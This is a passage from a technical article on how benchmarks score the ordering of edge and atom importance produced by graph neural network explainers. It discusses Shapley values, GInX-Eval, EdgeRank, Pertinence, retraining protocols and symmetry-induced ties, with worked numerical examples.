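| GATv2, Arxiv | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

On PubMed with GATv2, path products almost perfectly identify the edges that can change the predicted class, but their ranking is slightly worse than random as measured by tau. On Arxiv with GATv2, averaged attention has the higher tau, but its AUROC of 0.26 is far worse than random.

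These results are compatible because AUROC uses only pairs in which one edge can change the predicted class and the other can't. Tau uses every pair and, as in the 100-edge graph of the previous section, most pairs may consist of two edges with little effect. A tau of 0.11 is a failure if those effects are real and moderately large, but not if they are so small that their order is arbitrary. Computing tau only over edges whose effect exceeds some minimum would distinguish the two cases.

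The reference also depends on how one disturbs an edge. Deleting an edge can create an out-of-distribution input, so Shin and colleagues instead set its attention coefficient to zero. The softmax that follows makes each edge's weight proportional to the exponential of its coefficient, so an edge with a coefficient of zero still has some weight. Changing a coefficient from −1 to zero would even strengthen the edge, since the exponential rises from 0.37 to 1. GAT shrinks negative coefficients towards zero before the softmax and GATv2 does not, which may be one reason the correlations are so much lower for GATv2. Another reason, according to Shin and colleagues, is that the ranking of GAT's attention weights doesn't depend on which node receives the messages, which makes the weights more predictive.

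The choice of disturbance may also favour some explainers. A method that reads attention weights has an advantage if the reference comes from changing attention weights. An explainer based on deletion would have the same advantage if the reference came from deleting edges.

All these measurements perturb one edge of the full graph at a time, so edges that can substitute for each other rank at the bottom of the reference, no matter how much the GNN relied on them.

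### Shapley values

Shapley values, which some explainers already use as scores, are a common remedy for this. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the parts in S are present. The Shapley value of part i among n parts is

φ(i) = (1 / n!) · Σ [ v(parts before i, plus i) − v(parts before i) ]

where the sum covers all n! orders in which one could add the parts to an empty graph. The values of all the parts add up to the difference between the model's output on the whole graph and on the empty one. They therefore support statements about amounts as well as order, which makes them suitable for NDCG as long as none are negative.

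The usual objection is that an exact calculation takes too much computation. It needs the output for every subset of parts, which means 256 evaluations for eight edges but about 10³⁰ for 100. For some GNNs, message passing offers a shortcut, which GraphSHAP-IQ (2025) uses to compute exact values. Suppose the readout adds up one number per node. Each number depends only on the parts close enough to send messages to that node, and the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so one can calculate the values for each node's number separately and add them up. If no node can receive messages from more than ten nodes, counting itself, a graph of 100 nodes needs at most 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 evaluations. The shortcut fails if later layers combine the node terms in a nonlinear way, and it saves little in dense graphs, where a few rounds of messages reach almost every node.

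Approximations take less computation but can change the order. Perotti and colleagues approximated each motif's value from just two cases, adding the motif when all the others are absent and adding it when all the others are present. On graphs of brain activity, the approximate values had a median Pearson correlation of 0.997 with the exact ones, and the method let them go from 10 motifs to 100. But suppose a model outputs 1 if any of three parts is present, plus 0.4 if a fourth part is. The exact values are 0.33 for each of the three and 0.4 for the fourth, so the fourth ranks first. Averaging the two cases gives the first three parts 0.5 each and puts the fourth last. A benchmark that uses approximate Shapley values as its reference should compare their order with that of exact values on small graphs, because a high Pearson correlation doesn't rule out such reversals.

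Even exact Shapley values depend on what "absent" means, because changing the definition changes the function v. Perotti and colleagues tried two definitions for motifs. In the first, an absent motif loses all its edges. In the second, its edges switch state, so edges missing from the original graph appear. They chose the second because it can also measure the importance of a missing connection.

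### Three parts and two opposite orders

One might hope that these choices affect only the details of a ranking. A model with three parts shows that they can reverse it. Let

f = (a OR b) + 0.3c

where each part is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the OR term is 1 if at least one of a and b is present. With all three present, f is 1.3.

Removing either a or b leaves f at 1.3, because the other is still there. Removing c lowers f to 1.0. A part's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to f over the six possible orders of adding the parts. Part a adds 1 in the three orders where it comes before b and nothing in the other three, so its value is 0.5. By symmetry, b also gets 0.5. Part c adds 0.3 in every order, so its value is 0.3.

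| Definition of importance | a | b | c | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when the part alone is removed | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | c first, a and b tied |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | a and b tied, c last |
| Rise when the part is added to an empty graph | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | a and b tied, c last |

Kendall's tau-b between the two orders is −1, so an explainer that matches one reference perfectly gets the lowest possible score on the other, even though both references describe the same model, input and output. This happens whenever the weight of c is between 0 and 0.5. Above 0.5, both definitions put c first.

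If we replace OR with AND, the definitions disagree in another way. Removing a or b now causes a drop of 1, so removal and the Shapley values both rank c last. The third definition ranks c first, because adding a or b to an empty graph has no effect without the other. So adding single parts undervalues parts that need each other, while removing them undervalues parts that can stand in for each other, as with OR.

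The definitions serve different purposes. A chemist who can change only one atom and wants to alter the prediction should follow the removal order and start with c. That order would mislead an auditor who wants to know what the prediction is based on, because a and b together account for 1.0 of the 1.3.

All three definitions agree when the parts don't interact. If f is a plain weighted sum, each part adds the same amount whatever else is present, so its removal effect and its Shapley value both equal its term in the sum. This makes additive models an attractive source of references. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) generates formulas of roughly this kind for non-graph data and compares the exact contribution of each term with the explainer's estimate. But such models lack the interactions that make explanations hard to rank, and a GNN that passes messages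 through nonlinear layers usually has these interactions.

### White-box models

A hand-built GNN removes doubt about what the model learned, and we saw earlier how Nerini and colleagues used one to label edges. Monti, Bajardi and colleagues (2024), in *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers*, had taken the same approach to features. They built three types of node classifier with transparent internal logic and proved that the features that can change a classification are exactly the ones they had designated as important. When they tested explainers on synthetic and real data, they found that easily overlooked technical details often produced counter-intuitive results. However, their ground truth is an unordered set of features, so it doesn't rank them by importance.

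*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists white-box models in use, including linear models, additive models, decision trees and small networks with hand-set parameters. When such a model relies on only some of its features, the review suggests measuring accuracy, precision or recall. These measures all treat the reference as important/unimportant labels.

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to real molecules. They set the weights of 14 GNNs by hand so that each detects one chemical motif, and found no errors when they tested them on millions of molecules from the PubChem database. They give the label 1 to every atom in any copy of the motif and 0 to every other atom.

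In many of these molecules, a ranking would add nothing to the labels. If a molecule contains one copy of the motif and the model needs every atom of it, those atoms are equally important by removal and by Shapley value. But copies can overlap. Suppose the motif is a carbon bonded to an oxygen, and a molecule has one carbon bonded to two such oxygens. All three atoms are labeled 1, but removing the carbon destroys both copies, while removing one oxygen leaves a copy intact. If the output is 1 when the motif is present and 0 otherwise, the removal effects are 1 for the carbon and 0 for each oxygen, and the Shapley values are 2/3 and 1/6. Both measures rank the carbon first, and the model's designers could score explainers on that ordering without any new assumptions about the model.

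The amounts still depend on the output one chooses. Matuszek and colleagues gave each GNN two readouts. One takes the highest activation of any atom and has no upper limit, while the other combines the activations so that the result can't exceed 1. In the simplest hand-set network for the carbon–oxygen motif, the carbon would receive one message from each oxygen, so the first readout would give 2 and the second 1. Removing one oxygen would lower the first output by 1 and leave the second unchanged, although both models classify the molecule the same way.

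The choice of readout also affected explainers. Integrated Gradients perfectly separated motif atoms from the rest in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 models with the capped readout, but for only one with the other readout. A reference computed from the numerical output may differ between the two readouts, while one that depends only on whether the motif is present would stay the same.

White-box models are therefore the most promising source of rankings, since their designers know what the model does and can compute any of these definitions exactly on small graphs. But hand-set networks may behave differently from trained ones, and Matuszek and colleagues don't claim that the failures they found will be as common in other architectures, or even occur there.

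### Asking people

Human judges supplied the graded reference for search engines, but they can't see which edges a GNN relied on. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues chose graph tasks with computable answers because human judgment is expensive and unreliable.

Henderson and colleagues trained GNNs on ten measured properties of molecules, such as solubility and melting point, with and without two techniques meant to make explanations clearer. Medicinal chemists then chose between the resulting heatmaps and significantly preferred those from models trained with the techniques. The chemists judged whole heatmaps, so their choices don't establish which atom should rank first. A heatmap can also look right because it matches chemical intuition, even if the GNN used something else.

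Experts' knowledge is also often coarser than a ranking. *MolLedger* (2026) presents a GNN whose predictions are sums of atom contributions, and compares it with other methods on pairs of similar molecules. In one pair, a water-loving ring called piperazine is replaced by an oil-loving group, methylthiophene. The predicted property is logD, which is related to logP, and the Crippen contributions are shown for reference. From chemistry, we expect piperazine's atoms to lower logD and methylthiophene's atoms to raise it. By this standard, Grad-CAM made an error when it gave a positive score to one of piperazine's nitrogens. But the standard only gives a sign for each group and doesn't rank the atoms within it.

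Human rankings would be a suitable reference for plausibility if several experts independently ranked the same atoms and largely agreed. But such rankings can't show that an explainer is faithful to a GNN.

### What a benchmark has to declare

Before a benchmark scores order, its designers need to state what its reference ranking means. The choices that can change the order are these:

- **Data or model.** Crippen contributions and planting probabilities describe the data. They rank what the GNN used only if it learned the same rule, which good accuracy doesn't guarantee.
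- **Parts and output.** An order of atoms doesn't give an order of bonds or motifs, and an edge can change a probability without changing the predicted class.
- **Absence.** Deleting an edge, weakening its attention and replacing features with zeros are different experiments.
- **Company.** The reference may measure a part's effect when all the others are present, when none are, or on average over all subsets.
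- **Sign.** Strong evidence against a prediction may belong near the top or at the bottom.
- **Ties.** The designers need to set a minimum difference, below which two parts count as equal.

Stating these choices makes a score interpretable, but an explainer may still lose points for ranking parts correctly under a different definition of importance. A benchmark can guard against this by computing the reference under two definitions, such as removal effects and Shapley values, and scoring only the pairs of parts that both put in the same order. The concordance index allows this because it needs a reference for only some of the pairs. In f = (a OR b) + 0.3c, no pair would qualify, so the benchmark would leave that example out. With a weight of 0.7 for c, both definitions rank c above a and b, so an explainer that didn't would be wrong under either.

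## Testing an order by removing edges

Any reference ranking depends on how importance is defined, so some researchers test an explainer's order on the GNN itself instead. They remove the edges one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring edge, and record the GNN's output after each removal. The resulting deletion curve should fall early if the explainer ranked the most important edges first.

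Suppose the contributions in the eight-edge example are additive, so that removing edge a always takes away 50% of the original output. The table shows the percentage that remains under each of the four rankings.

| Edges removed | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 95 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 55 |
| 3 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| 5 to 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P and Q have the same AUROC and leave the same output after four edges are removed, but they differ at earlier steps. Averaged over all eight removals, 9% of the output remains for P, 10% for R and 28% for Q, compared with 44% for a random order. S also averages 28%, because its better start offsets removing edge a only fifth.

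The procedure for producing a deletion curve still assumes a definition of importance. In the earlier model f = (a OR b) + 0.3c, removing a, b and c in that order gives outputs of 1.3, 0.3 and 0. Removing c first, then a and b, gives 1.0, 1.0 and 0. The first order has the lower average output over all three removals, which favours a and b, as the Shapley values did. But the second has the lower output after one removal, which favours c. The curve measures each edge's effect after all the higher-ranked edges have been removed, so removing b has a large effect only because a is already gone.

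### Graphs unlike the training data

The bigger worry is that the GNN's output may be unreliable once edges are removed. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, Fang, Liu and colleagues describe a molecule that causes mutations because of its amino group. The GNN still predicts "mutagenic" when given only a carbon and a chlorine atom from that molecule, which are harmless. A fidelity score would count this fragment as a good explanation, but the GNN was trained on whole molecules, so the fragment is out of distribution and the output for it may be arbitrary.

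The problem is worse for graphs than for images. Changing an image's pixels slightly barely changes how it looks, but deleting one edge can split a graph in two or produce a chemically impossible molecule. If the output falls after a deletion, the edge may have been important, or the GNN may be reacting to a kind of graph that wasn't in its training data.

Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, tested edge removal with an explainer designed to be wrong. Their Inverse control swaps a dataset's edge labels, so that unimportant edges score 1 and important ones score 0. Removing the edges with the highest scores first should leave accuracy unchanged until the unimportant edges run out. They tried this on MUTAG and on BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset in which each graph contains either houses or grids. Accuracy fell anyway on both, so a drop in accuracy as edges are removed doesn't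 prove that the explainer found the important ones.

The same problem distorts scores that keep the explanation and discard the rest. Amara and colleagues measured how closely the explanation alone reproduces the GNN's original output. On MNISTbin, a dataset of handwritten zeros and ones converted to graphs, Inverse got the best score. On BA-2Motifs, random edge scores did best. The labelled edges scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on every dataset that had them except Benzene. Either the GNNs did not rely on the labelled edges or they could not process them in isolation, and these scores don't show which.

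### GInX-Eval

Amara and colleagues' remedy is to let the GNN get used to the damaged graphs before testing it. They adapted the idea from a 2018 benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, who retrained image classifiers after removing the supposedly important pixels. The graph version works as follows:

1. Run the explainer on every graph in the dataset and rank each graph's edges by score.
2. Remove the top tenth of the edges from every graph in the training and test sets.
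3. Fine-tune the GNN on the damaged training graphs, which means training it further from its existing weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test graphs.
5. Repeat with the top two tenths removed, then three, and so on.

If the top fraction t of the edges has been removed, the GInX score is

GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy

A high score means the GNN could no longer do the task without those edges, even after more training, so the edges carried information that the rest of the graph could not replace.

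One can remove an edge outright or set its weight to zero. Removing edges changed accuracy by about 0.1, while setting their weights to zero changed it by about 0.01. This difference comes from the architecture. In one of the layers that Amara and colleagues describe, the message along an edge is the neighbour's vector plus a term computed from the edge weight, so a weight of zero cancels part of that term but still lets the neighbour's vector through. They therefore removed edges outright in the main experiments.

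They used six graph classification datasets. BA-2Motifs and BA-HouseGrid are synthetic, MUTAG, Benzene and BBBP contain molecules, and MNISTbin contains digits. BBBP, which concerns whether compounds can cross the blood–brain barrier, is the only one without important/unimportant labels. The researchers used GIN on all six datasets and GAT on the four non-synthetic ones. They tested 12 explainers and three controls called Truth, Inverse and Random, where Truth uses the labels as scores.

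After fine-tuning on BA-HouseGrid, the controls gave the expected results. Accuracy fell sharply once a tenth of the edges had been removed under Truth, but began to fall under Random only after a fifth had been removed. It did not fall under Inverse. Fine-tuning also eliminated the drop in accuracy that Inverse had caused on MUTAG. This is good evidence that the earlier drops came from unfamiliar graphs rather than lost information.

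On every dataset except Benzene, Random raised the GInX score about as much as Truth did. (The workshop version by Amara and colleagues names BA-HouseGrid as the exception instead.) The researchers suggest that a random selection includes a few of the labelled edges, and because informative edges are strongly correlated, losing a few may do as much damage as losing them all. They also suggest that random edges may be correlated with the informative ones. Either way, we can't learn much about the order within the labelled edges from a protocol that barely separates them from a random selection.

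### What EdgeRank measures

GInX scores a selection at one level of removal. To score the order, Amara and colleagues combine the levels:

EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) · [ GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t) ], summed over t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

Each term is the extra error caused by removing one more tenth of the edges, multiplied by 1 − t so that earlier increases count more. Suppose the error rises by 0.40 when the first tenth is removed and never changes again. EdgeRank is then 1 × 0.40 = 0.40. If the same rise comes between t = 0.4 and t = 0.5, EdgeRank is 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24. If it comes at the last step, between t = 0.8 and t = 0.9, EdgeRank is 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08.

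The formula looks like a measure of order, but collecting the terms for each level shows that it is something more familiar. GInX(0.1) appears once with the factor 1 and once with the factor −0.9, which leaves 0.1. The same happens at every level up to 0.8, so

EdgeRank = 0.1 · [ GInX(0.1) + GInX(0.2) + … + GInX(0.8) ] + 0.2 · GInX(0.9) − GInX(0)

The positive weights add up to 1, so EdgeRank is the average error over the nine levels, with the last level counted twice, minus the error on the intact graphs. This is close to the area under the GInX curve, measured from the curve's starting height.

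Because EdgeRank is an area, it depends on whether an explainer finds the right edges as well as how it orders them. Suppose one explainer puts all the informative edges in the top fifth of its list but orders them badly. The error rises by 0.05 in the first tenth and by another 0.35 in the second, giving an EdgeRank of 0.365. A second explainer orders the informative edges correctly but fills the top three tenths of its list with irrelevant edges. The error stays flat until t = 0.3, then rises by 0.30 in the next tenth and by 0.10 in the one after, giving an EdgeRank of 0.27. The first explainer scores higher despite ordering the informative edges worse. This is reasonable as a comparison of the full lists, but it would mislead a reader who takes EdgeRank to be a test of order alone.

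The maximum EdgeRank also depends on the dataset. With two equally common classes, a GNN that has lost all useful information is still correct half the time, so GInX levels off at about 0.5. On BA-HouseGrid, where GIN starts with perfect accuracy, EdgeRank can't go much above 0.5. On datasets where the GNN starts with more errors, such as BBBP, the error can rise less, so a lower EdgeRank there doesn't mean that an explainer ordered the edges worse.

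#### Orders too fine to see

The steps of one tenth cause a more serious problem. The table shows the labelled edges as a share of all edges, on average.

| Dataset | Labelled edges | Removals needed to cover them |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 3.9% | 1 |
| BA-HouseGrid | 6.5% | 1 |
| Benzene | 17.5% | 2 |
| BA-2Motifs | 21.6% | 3 |
| MNISTbin | 23.5% | 3 |

A BA-HouseGrid graph has 817 edges on average, counting both directions, and about 53 of them have the label 1. The first step removes about 82 edges. If an explainer ranks all 53 at the top, this step removes them together, and reversing their order would leave the same graph after every step. The same is true of the two or three labelled edges in a typical MUTAG molecule. EdgeRank therefore measures whether those edges rank near the top, as AUROC already does, but not how they are ordered among themselves.

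On the other three labelled datasets, EdgeRank distinguishes two or three groups of labelled edges. Smaller steps would help, but every extra level requires another round of fine-tuning for every explainer. One round with GIN took between 24 seconds on BA-2Motifs and 225 seconds on MNISTbin. Since the order matters most at the top, adding levels only within the first tenth would be the improvement that takes the least extra work, though it would still roughly double the total.

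At the other end of the scale, EdgeRank includes levels at which some explainers no longer rank the remaining edges. PGMExplainer, SubgraphX and GraphCFE give most edges a score of zero, so once the edges with positive scores are gone, the order of removal is random, as Amara and colleagues point out. They therefore compare GInX scores only at a level close to the share of labelled edges, which is 0.1 for MUTAG and BA-HouseGrid. EdgeRank has no such limit, and on those two datasets it gives GInX(0.1) a weight of 0.1 and the levels beyond it the remaining 0.9.

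#### Which explainers did well

Gradient-based methods and Occlusion, which deletes parts of the input and records the change in output, had low EdgeRank scores. GNNExplainer, PGMExplainer, GraphCFE and D4Explainer scored well on both GInX and EdgeRank. PGExplainer and RCExplainer had low EdgeRank scores except on BA-HouseGrid, and Amara and colleagues conclude that these two methods find the most informative edges but can't rank them by importance.

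This last finding would be the clearest evidence yet that finding edges and ordering them are separate skills, but it is shaky. Elsewhere in the same paper, Amara and colleagues list PGExplainer and RCExplainer among the methods that do no better than Random on GInX. The rewritten formula is another reason for doubt. EdgeRank is an average of GInX scores, so an explainer with high GInX scores at every level must also have a high EdgeRank. A method can have a good GInX score and a poor EdgeRank only if its GInX score is good at some levels and poor at others. That could come from a bad order among the informative edges or from irrelevant edges mixed in with them. BA-HouseGrid, the one dataset on which the two methods supposedly ordered edges well, is also one where the order of the labelled edges cannot be seen.

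The good results also call for caution, because PGMExplainer and GraphCFE are among the explainers with many zero scores. Much of their removal order was therefore random, and random removal was already hard to beat.

#### The same formula under another name

The workshop version, presented at NeurIPS 2023, calls the score HomophilicRank and uses the same formula, but interprets it differently. According to this version, a high score also shows that an explainer gives similar importance to correlated edges, and the score penalises a method that picks one edge from a redundant group and ignores the others.

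The second claim is partly right. If two edges carry the same information, accuracy falls only once both are removed, so an explainer does better if it ranks both near the top. But the only part of the explainer's output that affects the score is the order of the edges, not their importance values. Suppose one explainer gives two redundant edges values of 0.90 and 0.89, another gives them 0.90 and 0.46, and both rank all other edges below these two in the same order, with values under 0.46. Both explainers get the same HomophilicRank, though only the first gave the two edges similar importance. "EdgeRank" is a more accurate name, although the score also depends on more than the ranking.

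### Effective Compactness and Pertinence

In their 2026 label-free benchmark, Nerini and colleagues remove edges in descending order of score, without retraining the GNN, until its prediction changes. The number of removals is the explanation's Effective Compactness, capped at 100 or the number of edges that can influence the prediction, whichever is smaller. Lower values are better. When the GNN predicts a number instead of a class, the count ends when the output moves past a set threshold.

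Effective Compactness says how soon the prediction changes but not what happens on the way. Pertinence fills the gap by comparing the explainer's deletion curve with curves for random orders of the same edges. Let K be the Effective Compactness, C(k) the GNN's output after removing the explainer's top k edges, and R(k) the output after removing the first k edges of a random order. For one random order,

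Pertinence = (1 / K) · (number of steps k from 1 to K at which C(k) < R(k))

The final score is the average over many random orders. Nerini and colleagues draw between 30 and 100 orders, stopping early if the average is precise enough or clearly different from 0.5. Usually, 35 to 40 were enough.

Suppose the prediction in the eight-edge example changes once less than 40% of the output is left. Averaging over all possible random orders gives these values:

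| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Compactness | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Pertinence | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Both metrics put P above Q, and neither needs a reference ranking. Swapping edges a and b at the top of P's list would leave Effective Compactness at 2 but lower Pertinence to 0.86, so Pertinence is more sensitive to order. But Q still gets a Pertinence of 0.65 with the important edges in reverse order, because finding the right edges is enough to beat most random orders by the fourth removal. Like EdgeRank, Pertinence measures both whether the important edges were found and how they were ordered, in a single score.

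#### Results for eight explainers

Nerini and colleagues used two-layer GCN and GAT models and explained 100 predictions for each combination of task and dataset. The table shows their edge results for node classification, averaged over three datasets: Cora, BA-Shapes, and a network of GitHub developers.

| Explainer | Pertinence | Effective Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 37.0 |
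| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 38.4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.84 | 39.6 |
| Deconvolution | 0.84 | 39.6 |
| LRP | 0.75 | 43.1 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 42.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 42.8 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 61.4 |

Pertinence separates the explainers much more clearly than Effective Compactness does. Changing a prediction takes almost the same number of removals with GNNExplainer as with LRP, but LRP's order beats random orders at 75% of the steps and GNNExplainer's at only 54%. Apart from GraphMask, all the explainers are within about six removals of each other, and the standard deviations across datasets and models are above 20.

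GNNExplainer's weakness is specific to edges. When Nerini and colleagues tested its ranking of node features instead, replacing them with values from an example of another class, its Pertinence was 0.90. Deconvolution scored higher on edges (0.84) than on features (0.58). A benchmark that reported one number per explainer would not show these differences between edges and features.

#### Ties and the stopping point

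Because the definition uses a strict inequality, a tie counts as a failure, and ties are common when most edges have no effect. Suppose one of eight edges decides the prediction and the other seven have no effect. The correct order puts the decisive edge first, so K is 1 and Pertinence is 0.875, because one random order in eight also starts with that edge. An explainer that ranks the edges at random averages 0.21. Its curve is flat until it reaches the decisive edge, and at those steps it can at best tie with the random curve used for comparison.

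So a random explainer does not score 0.5 in this case, and GraphMask's 0.43 could be better than chance. Nerini and colleagues recognise this when they attribute scores below 0.5 partly to ties, but in their guidelines they still advise users to reject explanations with a Pertinence below 0.5 as worse than random. Counting a tie as half a win, as AUROC usually does, would bring the random average in this example to 0.50 and raise the correct order's score to 0.94. A simpler check is to run a random explainer through the whole procedure and use its score as the baseline.

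Because the test stops when the prediction changes, it doesn't check the order of the remaining edges. R gets the same Pertinence as P because its one mistake comes after that point. Stopping there suits a user who wants to know what would overturn a decision, but it also means that the number of comparisons varies between explainers. For each random order, P's score uses two comparisons, Q's uses four, and the score of an explainer that changes the prediction with its first edge uses one. If the prediction never changes and K equals the number of edges, the last comparison is always a tie because neither graph has any edges left.

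Stopping early avoids the most heavily damaged graphs, where the GNN's output is hardest to interpret. Comparing the explainer with random orders also helps, because they remove the same number of edges. If both curves fell only because the graphs were unlike those the GNN was trained on, the explainer would have no consistent advantage. But a good explainer may remove every edge around one node, while a random order spreads its deletions across the graph, and one of the resulting graphs may be less like the training graphs than the other. Even the best explainer removes 37 edges on average, so the graphs can end up far from the originals.

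### Does retraining test the model or the data?

The drawback of fine-tuning is that the GNN being tested is no longer the one the explainer described. Suppose every graph in one class contains both a house and a triangle, and the original GNN uses only the house. An explainer that ranks the house first is right. But once the house is removed, the fine-tuned GNN can learn to use the triangle, so accuracy recovers and GInX scores the house as uninformative. An explainer that ranks both the house and the triangle at the top gets a high score, although the original GNN did not use the triangle.

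Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, found evidence of this gap in a related experiment. They used Grad-CAM to explain a GIN trained on BA-2Motifs, kept only the highest-scoring edges, and trained new networks on them. Although the edges had been chosen to explain a GIN, a new GCN did markedly better than a new GIN, especially when they kept 30% of the edges. Retraining measured what a given architecture could learn from the edges, but it didn't show whether the original GIN used them.

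Rezaei and colleagues still think retraining is useful, but they draw conclusions from it only when the new network does well. Their RoMie test trains a new network on only the most important edges, and their RoLie test trains one on only the least important. If the new network does well on the original test graphs, the edges it was trained on must have been predictive. If it does badly, the cause may be missing information, failed training, or the mismatch between training graphs with edges removed and intact test graphs.

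Deleting edges can leave atoms with no bonds. On MUTAG, a network trained on graphs with hardly any edges still reached 65% accuracy by using those isolated atoms. When the researchers removed the atoms as well, accuracy fell to 17%. MUTAG has two classes, so 17% is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, and missing information alone can't explain it.

Removing the top tenth of the edges in GInX and training on the rest is very similar to RoLie with 90% of the edges kept. Amara and colleagues base their main conclusion on a loss of accuracy, which they treat as proof that the removed edges were informative. By Rezaei and colleagues' rule, it is safer to conclude that the task can be done without the removed edges if accuracy stays high. The rule is stricter than GInX needs, however, because Amara and colleagues also remove edges from the test graphs, so the training and test graphs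 match. The Inverse control showed that the GNN could adapt to graphs with many missing edges.

If edges are also removed from the test graphs, a retrained network could learn to recognise a class from what is missing, because an explainer may remove a different pattern from each class. Rezaei and colleagues keep the test graphs intact partly for this reason, but their protocol has a problem that removing edges from the test graphs avoids.

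Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so the new GNN should plausibly resemble the old one more than a network trained from scratch would. However, fine-tuning lasts for up to 200 epochs, the same limit as the original training, and the published pseudocode passes the already fine-tuned GNN on to the next level. A better argument for fine-tuning is that it suits one of GInX-Eval's intended uses. Amara and colleagues recommend GInX-Eval for checking a dataset's labels and filtering out poor explainers, but not as a routine metric, partly because it takes a lot of computation. Checking whether labelled edges carry information about the class requires testing the data, which fine-tuning does well.

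The protocol affects which explainers score well. Without fine-tuning, Amara and colleagues always found gradient-based methods and Occlusion ahead of GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer. On the GInX scores, that order reversed on every dataset except Benzene. Retraining may not be the only cause, because the first test kept the explanation and the second removed it. Nerini and colleagues, who also left the model unchanged, put gradient-based methods first for edges. But retraining doesn't always favour GNNExplainer, which did about as well as random scores in most of Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, while Grad-CAM was relatively consistent.

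Rezaei and colleagues conclude that retraining can't produce a general ranking of explainers, because the results change with the dataset, the architecture and the share of edges kept. For example, PGExplainer found both the house and the cycle in BA-2Motifs when it explained a GCN, but it did no better than random scores when the researchers added a third class with a triangle. They recommend comparing explainers only on a fixed network and dataset, with a fixed explanation size.

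Testing the unchanged model is more relevant to claims about how edges rank in importance to a particular GNN, as long as the damaged graphs stay close to the training data. To account for graphs that don't, Fang and colleagues' metric, OAR, gives less weight to the GNN's output on unusual graphs. It holds the explanation fixed, randomly changes the rest of the graph, and uses a second network, trained on the same dataset, to estimate how typical each changed graph is. If the weighted average stays near the original output, the explanation contained most of what the GNN needed.

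Training the second network took 93.7% of the running time on a dataset of 70,000 digit graphs. Fang and colleagues therefore also propose a faster version, SimOAR, which drops that network and allows only a few changes to each graph. Both versions score a set of edges and ignore the order within it. Scoring the top edge, then the top two, then the top three, and so on would give a curve much like a deletion curve but with far less damage to each graph. Each point would need its own batch of altered graphs, but the GNN would not need retraining.

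## The case that some explanations have no order

A deletion test removes edges one at a time, so it needs a strict order even if the explainer gave several edges the same score. Some explanations arguably have no such order. The GNN's prediction may have depended on several parts equally, required all of them together, or required only one of them, no matter which. Ranking one of these parts above another then implies a difference that doesn't exist, and if a metric scores one ranking higher than another, an explainer can only get the higher score by chance.

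### Symmetry

Take a benzene molecule on its own, with six carbon atoms in a ring and the same features on every atom and every bond. Its six bonds must get equal scores, as long as neither the GNN nor the explainer depends on how we number the atoms:

1. Rotating the ring by one position only renumbers the atoms. The GNN's output stays the same, and a deterministic explainer that ignores numbering gives each bond the score it had before, wherever the bond has moved.
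2. The rotated molecule is the same graph as the original, so the explainer must also give each position in the ring the score it had before.
3. Each position now holds the bond that used to be next to it. Neighbouring bonds therefore have equal scores, and so do all six.

This holds for any definition of importance that ignores numbering, including removal effects and Shapley values. If an explainer still ranks the six bonds, the order must come from something other than their importance. GNNExplainer, for example, starts from a random mask, which can break the tie. A gradient-based method can also break it if the network takes a maximum over atoms, because some software passes the whole gradient to the first of several atoms with equal values.

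Partial symmetry also produces ties. The nine-atom molecule with a nitro group has a mirror line through the nitrogen and the ring. The two nitrogen–oxygen bonds are mirror images, and the six ring bonds form three mirrored pairs, so four of the molecule's 36 pairs of bonds have no order. In our earlier invented example, Explainer A scored the nitrogen–oxygen bonds 0.90 and 0.88. That gap can't reflect anything in the GNN, and neither can the 0.01 gap that put only one of the two bonds in Explainer B's top two.

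### Parts that need or replace each other

Parts can also be equally important without being symmetric. Indole has nine atoms, arranged as a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring that contains a nitrogen. No two of these atoms are interchangeable. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a molecule contains the whole of indole and 0 otherwise. The nine atoms are then equally important by removal and by Shapley value, as with the single-copy motifs we discussed earlier.

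Redundancy is the opposite case. If the rule is "contains a halogen" and a molecule has two chlorine atoms, either atom is enough. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of case to argue against scoring nodes by removing them one at a time. They call such nodes "complimentary", a confusing name for parts that can replace each other. If two parts need each other, removing just one reveals the effect.

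Zhang and colleagues' own explainer, GStarX, shows how a scoring rule can create an order among equal parts. It replaces the Shapley value with the Hamiache–Navarro (HN) value, which takes the graph's structure into account. They compare the two values on a chain of three nodes. The Shapley value gives a weight of 1/3 to the effect of adding an end node to the other two, while the HN value gives it a weight of 1/4.

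Now suppose the prediction needs all three nodes. Adding an end node has an effect only if the other two are present, so each end node's HN value is 1/4. The three values add up to 1, which leaves 1/2 for the middle node. The Shapley values are 1/3 each. Removing any of the three nodes destroys the prediction, yet the HN value ranks the middle one first because of its position in the chain. Zhang and colleagues want scores to reflect structural roles, so this may be what they intended, but a reader could easily conclude that the GNN relied on the middle node twice as much as on each end node.

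### Scoring an explanation with nothing to find

In the extreme case, no part of the graph is more important than any other. If a GNN has to detect boron and the molecule has none, the correct explanation arguably treats all atoms alike. Most of the metrics we have discussed cannot score explanations in this case. AUROC divides by the number of important–unimportant pairs, which is zero, and rank correlations divide by zero because the reference doesn't vary. If every part has the same positive importance, NDCG is defined, but it gives every order a perfect score.

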